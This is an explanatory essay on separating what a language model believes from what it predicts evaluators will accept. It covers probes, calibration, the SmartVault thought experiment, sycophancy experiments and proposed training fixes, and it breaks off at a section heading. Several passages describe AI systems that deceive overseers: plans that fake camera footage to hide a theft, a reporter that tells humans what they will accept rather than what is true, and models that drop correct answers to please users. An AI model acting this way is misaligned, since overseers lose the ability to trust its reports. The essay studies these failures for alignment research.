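# What a language model believes and what it predicts an evaluator will accept

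## How a language model answers a question, and which probabilities are involved

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chat systems such as ChatGPT answer questions by repeating this computation, adding one small piece of text at a time. Their developers first train the network on a very large body of writing, then train it further on the judgements of an evaluator, the person or model that supplies the training label or reward. Evaluators can be wrong, and a model trained to satisfy them may contain information about the world that its answers do not reveal. AI safety researchers call this information latent knowledge. To recover it, they would have to separate what the model believes from what it predicts an evaluator will accept, and it is not obvious that a network has beliefs at all. Answering a question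 involves several different probabilities, which are easy to confuse.

### Next-token probabilities

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To write an answer, the system picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) use the example of asking who directed *Fight Club*. The first draw may yield "David", and the second, based on the question plus "David", may yield "Fincher".

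The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a series of layers that recompute them and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers computed between input and output are the network's activations. At the end, the network produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter. If YES scores 2 points above NO (a logit margin of 2), YES is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as NO.

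In pretraining, developers run the network on passages of text and adjust its parameters so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so it is 0.7 for a token given 50% and 4.6 for a token given 1%. Over many passages, a network gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, therefore treat pretraining as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to data. The objective rewards common continuations whether or not they are true. A network may still track the truth as a way of predicting text, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare it with human beings, whom natural selection shaped for reproduction but who still get many facts right.

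In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions to test whether language models give true answers or repeat common misconceptions. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood under the training text. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave an answer about glass and reflected light, and the largest gave seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the larger models in a family generally did worse than the smaller ones. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues note in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that still larger models have since reversed that trend. The result therefore shows what imitation could produce in the models of 2021, but not how often current models make errors. Some errors do not come from imitation.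 GPT-3 gave 14,812 for 1241 × 123, when the correct answer is 152,643, and that particular mistake is presumably not common on the internet.

### What later training adds

A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, completes the sentence with George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

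Lambert divides this further training into three methods. In instruction tuning, the network learns from example replies. In preference tuning, evaluators compare replies, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model until its replies score well. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the evaluators' opinions with a check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution. Preference tuning in particular rewards an answer for being accepted, so it can help the model to estimate the probability that the evaluator will accept a given answer (the predicted acceptance).

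Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The system samples this text at random, just as it samples the answer, and the final probabilities depend on both the question and the particular reasoning that was written. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) sampled five reasoning passages for the same case and asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. In the two models they tried, roughly half of the variation in the stated probability for a given case came from which passage the model had written. They distinguish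 the model from the instance, which is the model together with the text in one conversation.

### Probes

Researchers who have access to the network can bypass its output and look at the activations. For this they train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as truth from activations. The commonest kind is linear:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The researcher runs labelled statements through the model, records a for each, and chooses w and b so that p comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The probe's only input is a, not the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

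Unlike the brain scan, the probe learns partly from the researcher's own knowledge, which enters through the labels. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, observe that this makes it harder to interpret a probe's output as the model's belief.

### Degree of belief, and how to score a probability

A model's credence, or degree of belief, if it has one, is the probability that the model itself gives to a claim about the world, such as the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A next-token probability is about text, such as how likely "Fincher" is to follow "David". Keeling and Street describe how researchers try to infer credences from a model's outputs. Some ask the model for a percentage. Some ask the same question 100 times and count the answers, so that 95 replies of "David Fincher" become a confidence of about 95%. Others present the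 claim with "True or False?" and take the probability of "True". Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but judge the evidence inconclusive. They also worry that even if the credences exist, all of these techniques might fail to track them.

Economists can pay people in a way that rewards them for reporting their beliefs honestly. In the scheme that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, a person states a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If the person's degree of belief is b, the expected payment changes with x at the rate 2(b − x), so it is highest when x = b and the person does best by stating what they believe. The amount subtracted from the dollar is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the claim is true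 and 0.49 if it is false, and lower is better. A language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its claims are true, so that 80% of the claims it puts at 80% are true. If a model states 90% confidence in a set of answers and only 60% of them are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of such gaps over bands of confidence. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If half of a set of statements are true, a forecast of 50% for every statement is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

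AUC (the area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC) measures separation as the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is for yes-or-no verdicts and averages the success rates on the two classes. If ten of 100 answers are lies, a lie detector that labels every answer honest is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the average of 100% on the honest answers and 0% on the lies.

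A high score on any of these measures is evidence of only one property. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic and trained linear probes on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98, but they were close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong.

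### One question, five probabilities

Suppose someone asks a model whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. TruthfulQA includes a question about this popular misconception. The model and the figures in the table are invented. Each figure is a probability that some method assigns to the answer "yes".

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| How often text of the kind found on the web continues with "yes" | 65% |
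| How likely the evaluator is to accept "yes" | 75% |
| The confidence in "yes" that the model states | 90% |
| The probability implied by the odds at which the model acts | 30% |
| What a truth probe reads from the activations | 10% |

The calculations behind these figures may all be correct. If 65% of the web pages that raise the question answer yes, then 65% is the correct forecast for a web page, and the correct forecast for a page from a rheumatology textbook would be much lower. If three in four evaluators hold the misconception, 75% is the correct forecast that an evaluator will accept "yes". The figure for "no" could be 40%, because some evaluators would accept either answer, so acceptance rates need not add up to 100%. The stated 90% is text that the model produces, and training favours a confident number where evaluators mark down hedged replies.

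Suppose a model must decide whether to warn about knuckle cracking, and its instructions specify how bad a missed harm is and how bad a needless warning is. It starts to warn when the ratio of the first to the second reaches 7 to 3. Someone who followed the instructions and switched at that point would have a degree of belief in the harm of 30%, since 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3. But a system that in effect counted the harm as 27 instead of 7 would switch at the same point with a degree of belief of 10%, since 0.1 × 27 = 0.9 × 3. An observer who sees only the decision therefore can't tell whether a system warns because it thinks harm is more likely or because it is more cautious.

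The probe's reading of 10% can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that one in ten of the test statements with that reading was true. The reading means that the activations resemble those that false statements produce. They might do so because the model represents the claim as false, or because it represents the claim as one that doctors deny.

Experiments have found several of these kinds of gap in real models. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held a model's answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the probability of the answer's tokens averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found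 one direction in the activations that tracked how often the model got a question right and another that tracked the confidence it stated. The two directions were almost at right angles, so either could change without the other.

Stronger models' outputs are more consistent. Smolin and Wilder posed the same decision as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet; a bet at 2 to 1, for example, corresponds to a threshold of 33.3%. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was called a bet, but such effects were largely absent in the strongest models. In clinical diagnosis tasks, Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions contained information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, though only a little in the best models. These results suggest that the probabilities in the third and fourth rows of the table are closer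 in capable models, but they do not settle whether either row gives the degree of belief, because stated confidence and decisions are both outputs that training on evaluators' verdicts can shape.

Which of the five numbers, if any, is the model's belief, and can anyone measure it separately from the others? The answer depends partly on what we call a belief in a neural network and partly on whether the available methods can distinguish the five numbers.

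### Lies, honest errors and answers with no belief behind them

The same false "yes" about knuckles can be a lie, an honest error or neither, depending on what the model believes. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will take it as true. They define an inaccuracy as a false belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, drop the condition about intent and count as a lie any false statement that the model believes to be false. On their definition, a model that says "yes" with a 10% degree of belief in that answer is lying. If its degree of belief is 90%, it has made an honest error, which better information could correct.

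Some answers have no belief behind them. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn, and it is hard to think of a belief that would have produced all three replies. Birthdays follow no pattern that a network could learn, so a model has little evidence for a date that its training text mentions only once. Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once.

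A model can also answer consistently without believing its answer. Cooney and colleagues consider a model trained to say that the sky is green. It is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to give those words in response to the question without internally marking them as false.

To sort real answers into these classes, Ren and colleagues ask the model each question three times without any pressure to deceive, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the replies agree, they count as the model's belief; otherwise, the model is treated as having no belief. They then compare the belief with what the model says under pressure. This method would distinguish the birthday guesses from a lie, but it has more trouble with the knuckle question. When evaluators share a misconception, the model gives the reply they accept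 even without pressure, so the invented model would say "yes" all three times. Unless the indirect questions produced conflicting answers, the method would classify the model as honestly mistaken, regardless of the probe's reading.

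## Reporting a belief versus predicting what an evaluator will accept

Asking a model the same question again cannot reveal its belief if training has rewarded it for giving the answer that evaluators accept. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows when the people training it cannot check the answer. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the center described the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

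### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The building protects a diamond with a camera and many machines that can stop thieves. The owners can watch the camera feed, but they do not know how to operate the machines, so they build an AI system to do it.

The main part of the system is a neural network called the predictor. Given what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good.

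Some of these plans may be too complicated for a person to follow. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and then tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predicted video would look the same as one of a successful defence, so people would approve the plan. The owners could install more cameras, but a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fooled all of them, and Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on the system failing to find one.

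The predictor may contain the information the owners lack. It can correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond after the theft only if its calculations account for the tampering. The owners could therefore add a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

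The owners still have to train the reporter, and they can't label plans they don't understand. The obvious approach is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and easily spot any tampering. The owners label these easy cases, train the reporter on them, and hope it also answers honestly in the difficult ones.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

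To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Once the values of some variables are known, it gives probabilities for the rest.

The two nets contain different variables. The predictor's net might have one for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor starts from the actions and the first part of the video, and calculates probabilities for everything else, including the second part of the video. The human sees the actions and both parts of the video, and infers what happened.

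Training could produce a reporter called the direct translator, which finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables and sets the human's location variable to match. If the predictor places the diamond in the robber's pack, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, whatever the camera shows.

Training could also produce the human simulator. This reporter takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a human who saw them would conclude. The table shows how each reporter answers when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

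| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

If humans label every training question correctly, the training data contain no cases like the bottom row. Both reporters then give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss and the data don't favor either one. Which reporter the owners get depends on the kinds of solution the training procedure tends to find.

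Christiano and colleagues give a reason to think the human simulator could be easier to learn than the direct translator. They imagine a world that is a grid of cells, where the objects people recognise are patterns of cells. A direct translator has to specify each pattern cell by cell, while a human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect the objects to behave. These rules may grow more slowly than the patterns as the objects get larger.

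A single human error can break the tie in favour of the human simulator. Suppose there are 10,000 training questions, both reporters answer each with a probability of 0 or 1, and a faked video fools the human labeller once. The direct translator gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, on that question and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.0001. The human simulator reproduces the error and scores 0 on every question. It can do this only when the error is predictable from the video and the actions, so it cannot predict when the labeller will press the wrong button by accident.

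A small difference in loss need not decide the outcome. Christiano and colleagues expect that a training method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate some errors. A method that needed only 10,000 examples, for instance, could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They think data errors are easier to deal with than the tie, and they discuss changes to training that might favour the direct translator.

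The two reporters can also differ in the probabilities they give. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the vault's actions include a harmless-looking step, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location. The predictor has learned that after this step there is a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People can see the step but do not know that it matters, so they give tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each.

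When people see the diamond on camera, they therefore treat these two explanations as equally likely. The human simulator gives tampering and a safe diamond probabilities of about 25% each, while the direct translator gives 49% and 1%. The simulator gives only a 0.5% chance that both are true, compared with about 6% if they were independent, because either one is enough to explain the video. This negative correlation could help identify a human simulator, although Christiano and colleagues describe how a reporter could learn to disguise it.

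### The report with the lowest expected loss

The effect of the evaluator's errors can be calculated exactly in a simple case. The following calculation is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p be the claim that the diamond is in the vault, and let x be all the information that the model has. The evaluator's label L is 1 if the evaluator marks the claim as true and 0 otherwise. The model reports a probability q, and its loss is the Brier score (q − L)². The calculation uses three probabilities:

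- b = P(p | x), the model's degree of belief in the claim
- a = P(L = 1 | p, x), the chance that the evaluator accepts the claim if it is true
- e = P(L = 1 | not p, x), the chance that the evaluator accepts the claim if it is false

Write m for P(L = 1 | x), the overall chance that the evaluator accepts the claim. The expected loss is

m(1 − q)² + (1 − m)q² = (q − m)² + m(1 − m)

The last term does not depend on q, so the loss is lowest when q = m. The evaluator can accept the claim when it is true or when it is false, and adding these two possibilities gives

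q = P(L = 1 | x) = b·a + (1 − b)·e

The model's best report is therefore its predicted probability that the evaluator will accept the claim. The Brier score still rewards an honest forecast, but the model is now forecasting the evaluator's label rather than whether the claim is true.

Suppose that the model has a degree of belief of 0.10 that the diamond is in the vault, because it expects a thief to take it and fake the video. The evaluator mostly relies on the video but occasionally hears about a theft in some other way. If the diamond is there, the evaluator accepts the claim 98% of the time, and if it is not, 95% of the time. Then

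q = 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.953

A model that reports its belief of 0.10 has an expected loss of (0.10 − 0.953)² + 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.772, compared with about 0.045 if it reports 0.953. Training on these labels would therefore push the model strongly towards saying that the diamond is safe, even though it believes the diamond is probably gone.

With a perfect evaluator, a = 1 and e = 0, so q = b and the best report is the belief. Occasional careless mistakes change the best report only slightly. If the evaluator gets 5% of labels wrong in each direction, the best report for a belief of 0.10 is 0.14. The gap in the example is large because e is high, meaning the evaluator usually accepts the claim when it is false.

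The formula contains b, but a model can produce the right q without calculating b. A human simulator could directly estimate how often people who see such a video say that the diamond is there. A well-calibrated forecast of the labels is therefore no evidence that the model has a separate belief about the diamond. Unlike in this example, real training does not find the exact optimum, and some methods, such as preference tuning, usually compare whole replies instead of scoring probabilities.

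### Recovering the belief from the report

If a model reports its predicted acceptance, it might seem possible to work backwards to its belief. Rearranging the formula gives

b = (q − e)/(a − e)

With the numbers above, b = (0.953 − 0.95)/(0.98 − 0.95) = 0.003/0.03 = 0.10, as expected. If the measured value of q is too high by 0.01, the calculation gives 0.013/0.03, or about 0.43, so an error of one percentage point in q raises b by about 0.33. If the measured value is too low by the same amount, the result is about −0.23, which cannot be a probability.

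Researchers cannot measure q this precisely in practice, because the probability of an answer can change greatly with the text before it, as Kim and Kang found. To calculate q, they would also have to separately measure a and e, the model's estimates of how the evaluator behaves. If e is 0.94, a model whose belief is 0.10 will report 0.944, but researchers who use 0.95 for e will calculate the belief as −0.20.

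The method works better on questions where the evaluator is reliable. With a = 0.98 and e = 0.05, an error of 0.01 in q changes b by only about 0.011. But the evaluator can usually answer those questions without the model's help.

When a = e, the evaluator is equally likely to accept the claim whether it is true or false, so q = e for every value of b and the belief cannot be recovered from q. This happens in the SmartVault if the evaluator judges only from the video and the actions, and the model already knows what both will be. The label then depends only on the video and the actions, so a perfect prediction of it contains no further information about the diamond.

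### Do real models meet the conditions?

The argument assumes that the model has a view, that it can predict what the evaluator will accept, and that the two sometimes differ. Christiano and colleagues consider only cases in which the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. They think a model is most likely to know this when it correctly predicts an event's consequences but denies that the event happened. For example, a reporter might deny tampering that the predictor has used to forecast the video.

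This is a strong argument if the predictor represents the tampering. But a network could also predict the video from a learned pattern, without representing the diamond's location in any usable form. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks will be messier than Bayes nets, and that they have no precise way to specify the functions that would translate between the two nets, or even to say why such functions should exist. If the model's concepts don't match human ones, it may be unclear what an honest translation would be.

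Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models for which the first condition is easier to check. They trained language models to make systematic errors when the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Linear probes on the models' activations, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

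The experiment shows that a network can represent a correct answer without outputting it. But these models had to output correct answers whenever "Bob" was absent, so their training favored keeping those answers available. Training would not favor this in a model whose evaluators always accept the same misconception. Such a model may still have learned the truth from other text, but the experiment does not show how often that happens.

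It is easier to believe that models can predict evaluators, since pretraining exposes them to people's mistakes and preference tuning rewards the replies that people choose. Christiano and colleagues point out that the SmartVault's predictor would also need a good model of human behaviour, and that the reporter could reuse that model. They expect the problem to remain even if developers prevented this reuse, because the reporter could learn to simulate humans on its own.

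In practice, too, evaluators sometimes reject true answers and accept false ones. For example, an evaluator who holds one of the common misconceptions covered by Lin and colleagues' questions will mark the true answer as wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised bad ideas and endorsed dangerous decisions. The company attributed the change partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

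### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user thinks or wants at the expense of accuracy. The simplest test is to ask a factual question twice, once by itself and once with a statement that the user believes a wrong answer. If the model is right the first time and wrong the second, it may have given an answer it does not believe in order to suit the user.

Researchers first have to rule out ignorance. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) count agreement with a false claim only if the model has shown that it knows the right answer under a neutral prompt. A model may also abandon a correct answer without adopting the user's, so *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) allows the answers "Yes", "No" and "Uncertain". It treats a change from correct to incorrect as consistent with sycophancy,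 but puts a change from correct to uncertain in a separate category because the model has not endorsed the user's belief.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They selected questions that a model answered correctly when the prompt was neutral, then added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model had rated most plausible. They attributed this answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

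The models often switched to the user's wrong answer, but they switched far more often when the same answer came from an apparently credible source. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

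In a further comparison, the model had initially got half of the questions wrong, and for those the suggestion was the correct answer. Opus 5 was much less likely than Sonnet 5 to defer to the user, but it was also much less likely to accept a suggestion from a credible source. Averaged over both kinds of question, Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

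#### Why a changed answer may reflect a changed belief

A user's opinion is evidence, though often weak. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 30%, and the user then says the answer is B. If users are three times as likely to say this when B is right as when A is right, the odds of A to B change from 60:30 to 60:90. A model that updated its beliefs this way would switch to B even if it had no tendency to please users. If it had started at 95% for A and 4% for B, the same statement would leave A well ahead, at 95:12.

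A correct answer to the neutral question shows only which option the model ranked first, so it cannot distinguish these two starting points. Shapira and colleagues also chose the most plausible wrong option, which makes a modest update more likely to change the answer. They do not claim that models follow Bayes' rule, and they regard sycophancy as a failure in which the model gives the user's assertion more weight than it deserves. On this view, the model may have changed its belief too readily, which is a different fault from concealing it.

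The formula for predicted acceptance shows why the report alone cannot establish whether a user's opinion changed the model's belief or only its expectations about the evaluator. Let p now be the claim that the user's answer is right, and suppose that b = 0.10, a = 0.98 and e = 0.05 before the user gives an opinion. The best report is 0.14. If the user's statement leaves b unchanged but raises e to 0.80, because this evaluator would now probably accept the claim even if it were false, the best report rises to 0.82. It would also rise to 0.82 if e stayed at 0.05 and the statement persuaded the model to raise b to 0.83.

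Shapira and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing who would see the answer. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. A model that agrees with users to please them should agree less when they can't see the answer, but the user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

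To check that the models had not ignored the instructions, Shapira and colleagues gave them a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the response. They report that the models understood the instructions and used them when relevant. The result counts against the idea that these models work out who is watching and adjust their answers to match.

This result is weaker evidence against a learned habit of agreement, because training could have rewarded agreement so often that the model agrees with the user no matter who will see the answer. The prompt also said in both conditions that the score depended only on factual correctness, so neither condition offered a reward for pleasing the user. Finally, a human simulator predicts what the evaluators who supplied its training labels would say, and those evaluators may not include the current user.

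#### Evidence from inside the model and from other signals

Shapira and colleagues also identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers in the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and performed about as well as before on general tasks. They also became less willing to accept corrections from credible sources, even though the researchers had not used any examples of such corrections to choose the weights.

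When they repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different samples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours appear to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights. This supports the view that sycophancy stems partly from how models take in new information. It does not establish that the new information changes a belief, since the shared weights might make the model repeat answers from the prompt whether or not it believes them.

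Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the user's attitude from the answer the user supplied. In short-answer conversations with open models, the user asked again, agreed with the model, called its answer wrong, or stated a correct or incorrect alternative. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. Saying "I think that's wrong" without giving an alternative made the models' answers unstable but did not steer them towards any particular answer.

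Tran also asked Qwen2.5-7B to classify its own answers as true or false and recorded the probability of "true". When the model had abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one suggested by the user, this probability fell by an average of 0.85. A model that believed the new answer would presumably have rated it true, so this looks more like accommodation than a change of belief.

The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and 200 questions, and other measurements from the same conversations conflicted. The model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy did not, while the probability of its answer tokens often rose. Tran argues that these signals cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. Researchers who relied on different signals could therefore disagree about whether the same user had changed the model's belief or only its answer.

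## Training methods meant to produce reports of belief

Since measurements of a finished model can conflict, some researchers have tried to train models to report their beliefs from the start. This requires a training signal that favours the honest answer even when the evaluator would accept a different one. Christiano and colleagues looked for such a signal by proposing ways to train the SmartVault's reporter, then trying to show on paper that each could fail.

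### The builder and the breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the search for a training method as a game between two players. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then invents a case in which the method fails, specifying how the predictor works, how the people who label the data reason, and which bad reporter could emerge instead of the honest one, the direct translator. The builder may reply that the case is incoherent, or that training would still produce the direct translator. If that reply fails, the builder has to propose another method.

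The breaker's case does not have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works for human-level systems could stop working soon afterwards, before anyone had time to replace it, so they want a method that works however the predictor reasons. They also require it to add only a little to the cost of training the predictor. If the breaker wins, that shows only that the method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail on the models developers actually build.

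### Better-informed evaluators

The two reporters did equally well when trained on easy cases. The builder's first fix is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated this observer would get the label wrong, while the direct translator would get it right.

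The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter can match the operator's labels in training, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through an unfamiliar property of its transistors.

AI assistants might teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues grant that such assistants could do science and explain their results honestly. The breaker objects that people might need far more computation to learn by experiment and argument what the predictor learned through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain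 why a protein folds as it does. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed human that the computing budget allows, and give wrong answers about whatever that human didn't understand.

Instead of relying on science, the builder can also search directly for the change to the human's Bayes net that gives the best predictions, which is called imitative generalisation. People would then use the improved net to label the data. But the net that predicts best may have no variable for the diamond, in which case people could not use it to say where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching human concepts to those in a different model of the world ontology identification.

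In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose better methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, some entrants suggested training the reporter on the verdicts of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead extrapolate to the verdicts of an evaluator who is more careful than any in the data but still misses some kinds of tampering.

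### Penalties on the reporter

Because better labels did not separate the two reporters, the builder turns to the training objective and adds a term, known as a regulariser, that depends on how the reporter works:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

Here λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. When the two reporters tie on the first term, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss. The builder therefore needs to penalize a property that the human simulator always has more of than the other reporter.

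An obvious candidate is a penalty on the reporter's complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's net. However, as in the imaginary world made of cells, the translation rules may become more complex than the model of human reasoning. Counting the people in a room is easy for a reporter if the predictor represents solid bodies, harder if it represents molecules, and harder still if it represents atoms or fields. Once the translator is more complex than the simulator, the penalty favours the simulator.

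A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the simulator must work through the human's inferences to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. But translation could still be slow, since there are 10¹³ variables to search, and simulation could be fast if the training questions require only easy inferences. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, because someone might design training questions on which translation is reliably faster. Making the questions harder would not be enough, since some hard questions, such as those that require decrypting a message, could be too hard for both reporters.

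The builder could also penalise a reporter for relying on results that the predictor calculates late, because the predictor may work out that a thief takes the diamond before it works out what the camera will show. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond permanently, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can establish whether the thief will take it. The penalty then favours a reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, because that reporter can answer earlier than an honest one.

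#### Using more than one predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would mean nothing in another predictor's net. The human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. In base 2, a reporter that works with 1,024 predictors gets a penalty of 10, and one that works with a single predictor gets a penalty of 0.

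A bad reporter can escape this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like. It then simulates a human when it recognises that predictor and gives nonsensical answers otherwise. The reporter has little to memorise if the predictor has a short description, and even a very large predictor can have one. A simulation of physics, for example, may contain a huge number of atoms that all follow the same few laws.

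Some prize entrants proposed training a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors. Direct translation may be the simplest solution for the first, weak predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that learns honesty early will keep it. The plan fails if a later predictor starts to use a second way of predicting alongside the old one. The reporter would then need a new translation for the second way, and adding a human simulator might be easier. If so, the reporter would translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a human for the rest.

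#### Checking answers against each other

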